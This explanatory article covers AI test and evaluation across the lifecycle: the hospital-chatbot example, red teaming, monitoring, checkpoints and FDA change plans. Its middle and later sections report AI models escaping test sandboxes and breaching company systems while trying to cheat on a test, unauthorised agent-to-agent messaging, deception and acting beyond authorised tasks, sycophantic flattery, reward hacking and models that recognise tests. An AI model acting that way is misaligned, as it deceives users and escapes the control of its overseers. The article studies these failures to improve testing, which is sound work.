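# Testing AI Systems Across Their Lifecycle, and the Limits of Human Testing Capacity

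## What does testing an AI system across its lifecycle involve?

Test and evaluation means running a system to collect data about it, then judging from the data whether the system is good and safe enough for a purpose. Engineers have long done this with aircraft, medical devices and ordinary software. Many testers want to start evaluating an AI system while it is still a plan and continue for as long as anyone uses it. The system's lifecycle runs from requirements and data through training, integration, release, use and updates to retirement.

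A hospital might build a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them how urgently they need care. The chatbot would use a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to write replies. The hospital would add written instructions, a chat window, a connection to patient records and a way to pass the patient to a nurse. A tester can examine the model alone or the whole system, and the two tests can give very different results.

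### The basic terms

Suppose testers give the chatbot 500 written cases and count how often it recommends the right level of care. This is a test, while deciding whether 460 correct answers are enough, given which 40 were wrong, is evaluation. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US Air Force has traditionally separated testing, which collects data, from evaluation, which compares actual with expected performance so that someone can make a decision.

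Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. In NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a testing standard from the US standards agency, verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against its intended use. If the specification says the chatbot must show the emergency number whenever a patient mentions chest pain, verification checks that it does. Validation checks whether the chatbot meets the hospital's need to get patients to the right place. A verifier can work from the specification alone, but a validator has to know the hospital and its patients. A chatbot can pass verification and still fail validation, for instance because whoever wrote the specification assumed that patients describe their symptoms fully.

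Sources define "testing" and "evaluation" differently. NIST treats evaluation as the umbrella term and testing as one strictly specified method under it, alongside others such as user interviews. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework for British government departments, reserves "testing" for checks on the whole system and "evaluation" for checks on the model inside it. There is no finished US standard to settle the difference. NIST's testing proposal was still a draft outline when the agency updated its project page on 30 July 2026.

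### From requirements to retirement

Testing starts with the requirements, which must be specific enough to measure. A tester can't measure "the chatbot must be safe" but can measure "the chatbot must send every patient with signs of a stroke to emergency care". Each measurable requirement also needs a feasible test programme, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for its own test teams. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends that a team ask at this point whether the problem needs AI at all, and what the system must never do.

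Testers then check the training data for missing records, wrong labels, groups of patients who hardly appear, and signs of tampering. They also compare the training data with the data set aside for testing. If the two are too alike, a good score is weak evidence that the model will work on unfamiliar patients. The model may also fail without testers learning much from it if the two are too different. Software can compute these comparisons, but there are few measures of whether the data match the conditions of real use. The Department of Defense therefore expects experts to judge that themselves, which for the hospital means having clinicians read records.

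During training, developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, and score them on examples held back from training. Most of this work runs automatically. In an example Boban gives, a model that scores 99% on its training data and 85% on the held-back data has probably memorised some of what it saw. A hospital that rents its model from a commercial developer would normally never see a checkpoint, and the developer knows little about the hospital. NIST describes this as a general problem of AI supply chains, where the developer understands the model, the customer understands how it is used, and neither fully understands both.

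Once training ends, testers put new questions to the finished model and probe its safeguards, the measures that should stop it from giving harmful help. Then they test the whole system with its users, where results can differ sharply from those of the model alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to three language models and then to members of the public who could consult those models. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with people they did so in roughly 66% to 73%, often because people left out symptoms. The people named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, so many of the models' correct suggestions did not make it into their final answers. Participants who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their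 own knowledge, named a relevant condition more often than those with a chatbot.

The models in that study date from 2024, and a newer result is more favourable. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots built on the same Google model, one with minimal instructions and one with a structured procedure for preparing a patient for an appointment. Clinicians rated the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the reviewed conversations with the structured version, against 50.6% with the plain one. This shows how much the instructions given to a model matter, and a test of the model alone would have missed the difference. The result does not overturn the earlier finding, because every participant had a chatbot and nobody checked whether patients could name their condition.

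Before release, the hospital also needs to know that staff can override the chatbot or shut it down, and how long a shutdown takes. After release, testers watch for drift, a change in performance as patients, illnesses or habits of use come to differ from those in the model's training data. Each update requires regression testing, which repeats earlier tests with known results to see whether the change broke anything. Boban adds that when the chatbot is retired, someone should confirm that the hospital has archived or deleted patients' data as its rules require.

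### The kinds of test and the people they need

Automated question sets are the cheapest tests per answer. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body for advanced AI, worked in its first year. Software puts questions to the model, and another model grades the open-ended answers. People still write the grading guides, and human experts score a sample of answers to calibrate the automatic grader. A light round of tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. The institute advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because they do not resemble ordinary use.

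In an agent task, the system uses tools to complete a task in many steps. The institute often has the model find a "flag", a piece of data hidden in a target computer system, so that software can score success automatically. People spend most of their effort designing the task and building the scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools and handles errors. For the hospital, an agent task might be to book the right appointment in a copy of the real booking system.

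In expert red teaming, people with relevant knowledge search the system for weaknesses. They may follow a set scenario, or start from a broad goal and see how far they can get toward it using the system. The AI Security Institute found that this gives deeper insight than automated testing but is less broad, and its red teamers usually try each scenario only once. A full exercise can take several weeks.

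Human uplift studies compare people who have the AI with people who do not. The institute uses them to see whether a model would help someone do harm, but the same design can measure benefit, as in the study by Bean and colleagues. That study covered ten scenarios and three models. It needed 1,298 participants, three doctors to write the scenarios and four others to list the plausible diagnoses.

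A trial with real patients takes even more supervision. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google medical chatbot with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. One of seven physicians watched each conversation live, ready to stop it, and afterwards went over any errors with the patient. After a review of each patient's records eight weeks later, three clinical evaluators rated the conversations and the diagnoses. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, and the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. The result is encouraging for a supervised chatbot in one clinic, which had already screened out emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints.

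Software can do much of the routine monitoring, such as tracking response times, unusual inputs and how often staff override the system. People set the alarm thresholds, investigate incidents and decide whether to withdraw the product. They also need to stay good at the underlying job. For example, a nurse who has stopped assessing patients unaided will be poor at checking a chatbot's assessments.

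### Why nobody can test everything

Traditional test design draws broad conclusions from a few measurements. Engineers measure an aircraft at selected speeds and altitudes and assume that its behaviour changes smoothly in between. They know from physics where this assumption fails, such as near the speed of sound. Comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states therefore depends on being able to describe its range of operation and estimate its behaviour between and beyond the test points. The Department of Defense concludes that, for several reasons, this is no longer feasible for many machine-learning systems.

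An AI system's outputs are unpredictable in practice, and testers have no theory for predicting where its behavior will change sharply. Small changes in the input can also change the output. In an extreme case reported by Bean and colleagues, two people sent a chatbot very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A tester who had tried only the first message would have concluded that the chatbot handled this emergency correctly.

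Many models are also opaque. A language model may have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and most have no straightforward meaning that a tester could use to decide which cases deserve attention. This is part of what the guidebook calls high dimensionality. The number of possible situations is just as unmanageable. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient give more than a million combinations, before anyone varies the wording. NIST describes a "combinatorial explosion" of things to evaluate with finite time and resources.

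The remaining reasons concern the model's training data and how often the model changes. The chatbot's behaviour depends in complex ways on its training data, so a gap in the data can leave the chatbot with a weakness that test cases drawn from the same source will miss. Developers also change these systems quickly. By the time the hospital has its results, the developer may have replaced the tested version, and the evaluators have to infer the new version's behaviour from the old version's results.

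Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, writing for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dispute that any of this makes AI special. They point out that ordinary software can also behave unpredictably, and that a change of a byte or so in the input once let attackers take control of a widely used web server. They want AI testers to build on four decades of software testing instead of starting again. Their examples show that the difference between AI and ordinary software is partly one of degree. But they don't make exhaustive testing feasible, because they show that tests miss faults in ordinary software too. If anything, the hospital's case is harder than the guidebook's. The Department of Defense leaves most of the detail on generative AI, which writes text or makes images, to later editions, and notes that people often use such models for tasks nobody trained them to do.

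Testers therefore need two kinds of evidence. A representative sample of cases can show how the chatbot does on average. To learn how badly it can fail, testers have to search for failures, using each result to choose the next attempt. The guidebook assigns this search to red teaming, which is one part of test and evaluation and doesn't replace the rest. Spring and Bawa also treat it as one part, but define it more narrowly as work by third parties. Majumdar and colleagues call it a small part of a larger set of tools, and criticize current practice for concentrating on finished models. They distinguish red teaming of the model from red teaming of the system. In the hospital, testers red teaming the model might try to talk the chatbot into recommending a dangerous dose, while those red teaming the system might check what happens when it hands a patient over at night and no nurse is on duty.

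### What limits the testers

Human testing capacity is how much testing people can do in a given period. It depends on how many testers there are, how many hours they have, what they know, which tools they use and how much of the system they can access. A shortage in any of these can delay testing. Ten more testers will not help the hospital if the developer refuses to say what data the model was trained on. For this reason, the Department of Defense tells its staff to write such access into contracts.

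Expertise is especially hard to replace. In the study by Tan and colleagues, clinicians' and patients' ratings showed no significant correlation, so neither group could have replaced the other. Together, three clinicians reviewed 272 of the 866 conversations, all from the 500 in which the patient finished the procedure. No clinician rated the 366 that patients broke off, which might include some of the worst exchanges. Patients can also be scarce. Brodeur and colleagues raised the payment per conversation from 25 to 50 dollars midway through their study, after slow recruitment.

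Lifecycle testing requires more work from all these people. Work on the data requires experts at the start, and manual effort rises again as tests become more realistic. After release, the Department of Defense expects programmes to keep test teams that they might otherwise have cut or disbanded. Updates add to the workload. The Boston trial ran for about eight months. If the hospital retrained its model every three months, a schedule Boban uses as an example, it would replace the version under test twice during a trial of that length and need the same seven physicians again for each new version.

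## Why test before the system is finished?

Testing early adds work for testers, whose time is scarce, and much of what they examine will still change. The oldest reason to do it anyway is that faults cost less to fix when found early. Other reasons are that late testers can't reverse some decisions and that a model can do harm before its developer releases it.

### Is a fault cheaper to fix early?

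Later work builds on earlier work, so an early mistake spreads. Suppose the hospital's requirements leave out patients who write in Spanish. In the first week, someone can fix this by adding a sentence. A year later, the hospital may have to rewrite the chatbot's instructions and the test cases, retrain the nurses who take over conversations, and perhaps look for a different model.

The best-known figures on how much more effort it takes to fix mistakes later come from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who reported the effect in 1976 and in his book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). He used data from large systems built at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s. In one of his charts, a mistake in the requirements took about 40 times as much effort to fix during acceptance testing, when users try the product, as during the requirements stage. Another chart showed a rise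 of about 100 times for large projects before delivery. His data on small projects showed a less steep rise.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the claim through the literature and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or his related work. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sources for the claim, but only Boehm's book contained real project data, and four of the other sources were invented examples. Menzies and colleagues also found later reports based on real projects, but could no longer obtain the underlying data.

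They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, medical devices and consumer applications. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded where each fault entered the project and where someone removed it. The researchers divided the time spent in each review or test by the number of faults it removed. The table gives the median minutes per fault. A unit test checks one piece of code, an integration test checks several pieces together, and a system test checks the whole product.

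| Where the fault entered | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 | too few cases |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, but one elsewhere in the data was: mistakes made in planning took 24 minutes to fix at unit test, compared with 8 at the first review. The researchers found nothing close to a 40-fold rise, even though their method makes late fixes look slower, because a long test that finds few faults gets a high time per fault.

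Delay may still make faults slower to repair. Repair times in the study varied so much that a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed. The slowest tenth of requirements faults took at least 42 minutes to repair at the first review and at least 126 at system test. Most projects were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of two months, and the data stop before delivery. All the teams used the same management method, in which developers check their own work early against a list of their usual mistakes. They removed 44% of faults before anyone wrote code, which may be one reason the late repairs were quick. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in very large or complex systems.

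Neither Boehm's figures nor the newer ones come from language models. Menzies and colleagues suggest that one reason late repairs can take little work is that modern tools let programmers reorganise code quickly. But a programmer can't teach a trained model about strokes by correcting a line of code. How much work a repair takes depends on where the fault lies. The hospital can rewrite the chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, and Tan and colleagues showed how much instructions can matter. But if the training data contain hardly any elderly patients, someone has to collect and label more records, retrain the model and repeat the tests.

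Menzies and colleagues use an aircraft carrier to make a similar distinction. A bad decision about the ship may be too expensive to reverse, but engineers can keep changing the software for its lifts and radar displays. The hospital's instructions are more like that software, while the underlying model is more like the ship. The cost argument is therefore plausible for training data but weak for instructions, and neither case justifies applying Boehm's multipliers.

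### What late testers cannot repair

Even if every repair cost the same, late testers would depend on decisions others had already made, as the Department of Defense argues in its guidebook. Testers can't try a complete system under every condition, but early in development they can identify which of the most important parts of the design haven't yet been shown to work. If the hospital's plan depends on the chatbot recognising a stroke from a frightened relative's message, testers can try that with a rough prototype before anyone builds the connection to patient records.

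The guidebook recommends trying several designs with several ways of using them, which the military calls concepts of employment. For example, the hospital could let the chatbot advise patients directly or have it draft advice for a nurse to approve. If testers have tried both, the hospital knows what it can switch to when one has problems.

Early testers should also look at a model's worst behaviour separately from its average, because changes that improve average performance can make rare failures worse. A team that chooses between versions by average score might therefore pick the one that makes the most dangerous mistakes. How much rare mistakes matter depends on the job, so someone who knows the job has to tell the team how serious they are before it chooses a version.

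A related problem is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The guidebook compares this to an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work. If the hospital's developer rewarded short conversations during training, the chatbot might learn to stop asking about symptoms. An early tester can point out the bad incentive before the developer spends months training the chatbot with it.

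The choice of data limits later tests in the same way. Developers usually want training data that resemble the data the system will process in use. The Department of Defense warns that such data can be insufficient, or even counterproductive, when the system must handle very rare events well. Records that match the hospital's ordinary patients might include almost no strokes. A tester who discovers this a week before release can report the problem but won't have time to collect the missing records.

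Testers may also want the system to record how it reaches its decisions, so that they can tell a sound judgement from a lucky one. In military equipment, the recording tools add weight and use space and power, and the customer has to include them in the contract. Records of how the system performed during development can help testers judge how it will do in conditions they haven't tried, which may reduce the number of later tests. They also indicate how much its behaviour is likely to change with updates.

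The guidebook supports early testing mostly with professional judgement. It doesn't compare projects that brought testers in early with those that brought them in late, and its section on early involvement gives no cost figures. Its most concrete example is an analysis of two failures of Cruise's self-driving cars. One cause was a design that could not predict what would happen after a pedestrian stepped in front of another vehicle. Testers could have found that weakness late, but fixing it would have meant changing the design. The analysis also lists missing standards, outdated maps and inadequate testing as causes, so it can't show that earlier testing alone would have prevented the accidents.

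### Harm before release

Testing before sale protects customers, who are the people at risk from most products. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI can also do harm before it is released. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, points out that a thief could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, and the model itself might pursue goals nobody gave it, during training or while staff use it. METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before many of their own staff use a model, and to forecast what the next model will be able to do. It still considers testing before release necessary. A few months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that build them.

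In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents on computers that were meant to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were largely looking for a way to cheat on the test. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have covered it.

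According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

Marius Hobbhahn, a co-author of the paper by Stix and colleagues, heads Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests AI models. In a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, he wrote, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expects a capable model with bad goals to do damage as early as training or internal testing. The article presents his view as part of a case for bringing in outside testers during training.

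The breach supports Hobbhahn's claim for models that can act for long periods with powerful tools, but the claim is too broad as a general statement. The hospital's chatbot can't give patients bad advice until they use it, and criminals can't misuse a model before its release unless they steal it or are insiders. Hobbhahn also runs an organisation that would do some of the extra testing, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

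The breach also happened during a test, so testing earlier can't be the whole remedy. A company that tests a dangerous model earlier also needs secure test computers earlier. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, stronger isolation and monitoring all help, but it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

More tests might not have prevented this breach, because OpenAI already had some of the information it needed. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model.

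OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight during the investigation. It has since required such monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This requires on-call staff with the authority to stop an expensive run.

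OpenAI was more cautious with another model, Astra. In August, after internal tests, it said it could not rule out that the upcoming model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had tightened its security weeks before it was sure of this, which it could not have done if it had first tested Astra just before release.

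### What checkpoints can and cannot show

Developers can test several checkpoints in sequence to see whether a behaviour is becoming more common during training. OpenAI found such an increase in cheating, but too late to help. If testers had seen the increase in June, they could have asked what the training was rewarding.

Early versions may also be worse at hiding things. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a co-author of its safety assessment made this argument in a discussion started by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the Alignment Forum. Anthropic had tested early versions of the model as well as the final one. The co-author thought that if Opus 4 were skilfully deceiving its testers, an earlier version would very likely have slipped up at some point. The argument is reasonable for a model that learns to deceive gradually, but weaker for one that learns to recognise tests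 before it learns to do anything worth hiding.

One objection to early testing is that a checkpoint isn't the model people will use. Later training can add a dangerous ability or remove an unwanted behavior. An early version may also fail a task only because it hasn't learned to follow instructions or use its tools. Even a fully trained model can behave very differently once its developer has built a product around it. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding computer systems during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of ordinary ChatGPT.

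A good result from a checkpoint is therefore poor evidence that the final product is safe, but a bad result can be useful straight away. If a half-trained model can already break into well-protected computers, its developer has to secure the model now, whatever the finished version can do. A bad early result might lead the hospital to collect more data, or to give up on a model before paying to connect it to patient records. The hospital still has to test the finished chatbot with patients.

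### Tuning to the test

Repeated testing can also make the tests less reliable. nostalgebraist read Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 as describing a process in which developers run the same tests on many versions, use the results to guide training, and release a version once it passes enough of them. The released model will then do well on the tests because it was chosen for passing them. It may just be the first version to pass by luck, with the same faults as the other versions in situations nobody tested.

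The more flawed versions developers test, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. Suppose a seriously flawed version has a 5% chance of passing all the tests. If developers try 20 such versions and accept the first that passes, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This assumes the versions are independent, but versions from one training run resemble each other, which lowers the figure. However, developers also adjust the model after each failure, and they may teach it to pass the test without making it safer.

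Two people who co-wrote Anthropic's assessment replied. One said the description didn't fit this release, because the team had not trained hard against a fixed set of alignment tests and had kept changing how it probed the model. This co-author conceded that changing the tests doesn't remove the problem, since developers could keep going until their best testers stop finding faults. The other said that when the team had used one test heavily in training, it gave more weight to different tests in its final judgement. But the team had not deliberately set any tests aside until the end. Both said the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe.

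Setting some tests aside would make accepting a flawed model much less likely. In the example above, suppose a flawed version that passed the first tests also had to pass a new, equally demanding set, again with a 5% chance of passing by luck. The overall chance of accepting a flawed model would fall from 64% to about 3%. But a reserved set works only once because, as nostalgebraist pointed out, if the model fails and developers use the result to repair it, the set has become part of the development process. Testers then need another set, which experts have to find time to write.

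### Can testers stay independent?

A tester who spends a year with the engineers may start to share their hopes for the product, or be reluctant to criticise a design they helped to choose. Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. Chan told Axios that AI companies let them in voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side." He was describing tests of unreleased models in general, so the problem also affects testers who wait until the end, though those who arrive early probably depend on the developer for longer.

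Developers can reduce the conflict by dividing the testing between different people. In the projects that Menzies and colleagues studied, developers tested their own code, and another group often ran the integration, system and acceptance tests. The hospital could have one tester work with the engineers from the start and another examine only the finished chatbot, using cases the engineers have never seen. However, this requires two testers, and the hospital might otherwise have had only one.

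METR recommends that the companies building the most capable models disclose their safety measures, let independent experts examine them and protect whistleblowers better. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, independently investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. This shows that outsiders can examine an unreleased model and still publish separately, although in this case they did so after the harm.

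### A late test that stopped a release

Final tests are still needed. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other of whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

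OpenAI had good reason to expect better. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, reported a pre-release test in which an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding computer systems in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to what its developers intended. If OpenAI had relied on those results for the next version, it might have released a model that was worse in these respects.

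Testing earlier checkpoints could have saved OpenAI part of the training if the deception was already visible in them. If it came from the last stage of training, only a late test could have found it.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a tentative essay from 2026, argues that delaying a model's release may do harm by widening the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI available to everyone else. This objection is strongest when a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it internally at full speed. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as in users' hands. To know whether they are, its testers have to examine a model before staff start using it.

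## Why keep testing after release?

A test result applies to one version of a system, with certain tools, under the conditions of the test. After release, any of these can change, and the result may no longer hold. Some faults are also too rare or unexpected for testers to find in advance, and only show up when very many people use the system.

### How results go out of date

The most obvious cause is an update. The developer can replace the model the hospital rents, and the hospital can change the system itself. For example, if the hospital lets the chatbot search the web, the chatbot may start repeating advice from pages no tester has seen.

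Drift is another cause. For example, patients who have come to trust the chatbot with coughs might start asking it about their medicines. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that US quality rules for medical devices are poorly suited to drift. The rules require manufacturers to verify a device again when its design changes, but the performance of generative AI can get worse without any distinct change.

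Finally, outsiders may get more out of a model than its testers did. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation, but they have limited time. Users can later find better prompts, train the model further or connect it to new software. Someone may also publish a new way around its safeguards. The earlier test results then make the model look weaker or safer than it is, even if its developer hasn't changed it.

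The AI Security Institute has suggested three kinds of event that should prompt a new test:

- A model overtakes the best existing models. Testers could notice this from its scores on general benchmarks, even halfway through training.
- A released system changes significantly, for instance because the developer gives it web search or lets customers train it on their own data.
- Progress elsewhere lets users get more from the same model, for instance when someone releases better software for running models as agents.

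The institute described this as a more sophisticated approach than the one it was using at the time. It suits an agency that looks for dangerous new abilities, but the hospital would have to add changes in its patients to the list. It would also need to retest at fixed intervals, in case it missed a change. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* recommends such periodic checks for AI agents in particular, because their behaviour can change as they interact with their surroundings.

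### How monitoring works

Monitoring usually starts with a sample of real use. Suppose the hospital's chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one of them. A clinician who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations each day will find a dangerous one about once every 50 days. The clinician will find common faults, such as confusing explanations, much sooner.

To catch rare faults, software checks every conversation and flags the suspicious ones. It might flag any mention of chest pain where the chatbot did not show the emergency number, or any patient who came to the emergency department a day after the chatbot told them to rest. The software finds only the kinds of problem its designers thought of, so the random sample remains useful for finding others.

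People then review the flagged conversations, which is most of the work. Suppose the software catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On an average day, it will flag about 50 harmless conversations and roughly one dangerous one. With the random sample, a clinician would have about 70 conversations to read, which would take almost six hours a day at five minutes each. The hospital could make the software less sensitive, but would then miss more of the dangerous conversations. It could also have a model do the first round of reading, if it had reason to trust that model's judgement.

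Incident reports from patients and staff can reveal problems that nobody wrote a flag for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects such reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. But incident reports can't show how often a system fails, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported. For example, a patient who got bad advice and recovered anyway may never find out that it was bad.

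When reviewers confirm a fault, they should add it to the regression tests. Under the British framework, teams should also keep a record of versions. Without one, they may be unable to reproduce a fault or tell which change caused it.

A hospital that rents its model has to find out that the model has changed before it can test the new version. The FDA has asked for ideas on this, including contracts and technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One cheap control would be to ask the model the same few hundred questions every night and look for sudden changes in the answers.

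The last resort is a rollback to an earlier version. This works only if someone has kept that version and it still runs with the systems around it. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the hospital may have to switch the chatbot off and send patients to its nurses. With medical devices, the regulator sometimes makes the decision instead of the manufacturer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's powers of correction as strong because it can order recalls and require changes to devices already on the market.

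Privacy limits testing after release. Reviewers have to read what patients wrote in confidence, and they may also need patients' later medical records to learn whether the advice was right. Removing names helps, but an unusual illness can still identify someone, and removing the details of the illness makes the conversation useless for review. The hospital may also be unwilling or legally unable to share conversations with the developer, even though only the developer can repair the model. These problems have no settled answer yet. The FDA listed patient privacy among the topics in a request for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

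### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users when it should have been honest or careful with them. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

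The update combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

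OpenAI's automated tests and A/B test generally gave good results. The A/B test gave a small number of users the new version to compare it with the old one, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly looked for harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length. Some disliked the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy.

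The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update, mainly because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Many users reported that the model flattered them excessively and even supported delusions and destructive ideas (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI watched early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

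OpenAI then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would block future releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if test scores were good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned an extra trial stage for volunteers to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

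A better test before release could have caught this fault. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had a section against sycophancy. But OpenAI had no release test for it. The company had also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, but it had not yet made this use a main concern of its safety work.

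Monitoring caught within days a fault that the trial had missed, but by then the update had reached everyone. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, though it might not have revealed the fault any sooner, because the people in the trial liked the new version. Ratings are a poor way to detect a fault that pleases users, so someone has to read the conversations and judge whether the answers were good for the people who got them.

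### Agreeing on changes in advance

US medical device law contains a form of lifecycle testing. Normally, a manufacturer has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a problem for AI devices, which manufacturers may want to retrain often. In its application, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

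The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the manufacturer list the specific changes it intends to make. The manufacturer should also explain how it will develop, test and introduce each change, including what will prompt an evaluation, which results count as a pass, and how it will keep the test data separate from the training data. Finally, it should assess the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

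In a webinar, the FDA gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. The plan allows the manufacturer to make the software faster as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight into use. The manufacturer needs a new application to use the software with a different dose of the drug, because the plan doesn't cover dose changes.

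*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, an AI tool for diagnosing a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original targets for detecting patients with the disease and correctly clearing those without it. The developers had to confirm that it did no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set.

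The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020. Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. The plans are optional, and most manufacturers have not used them. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also finalised principles for other countries that want to adopt the plans, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports.

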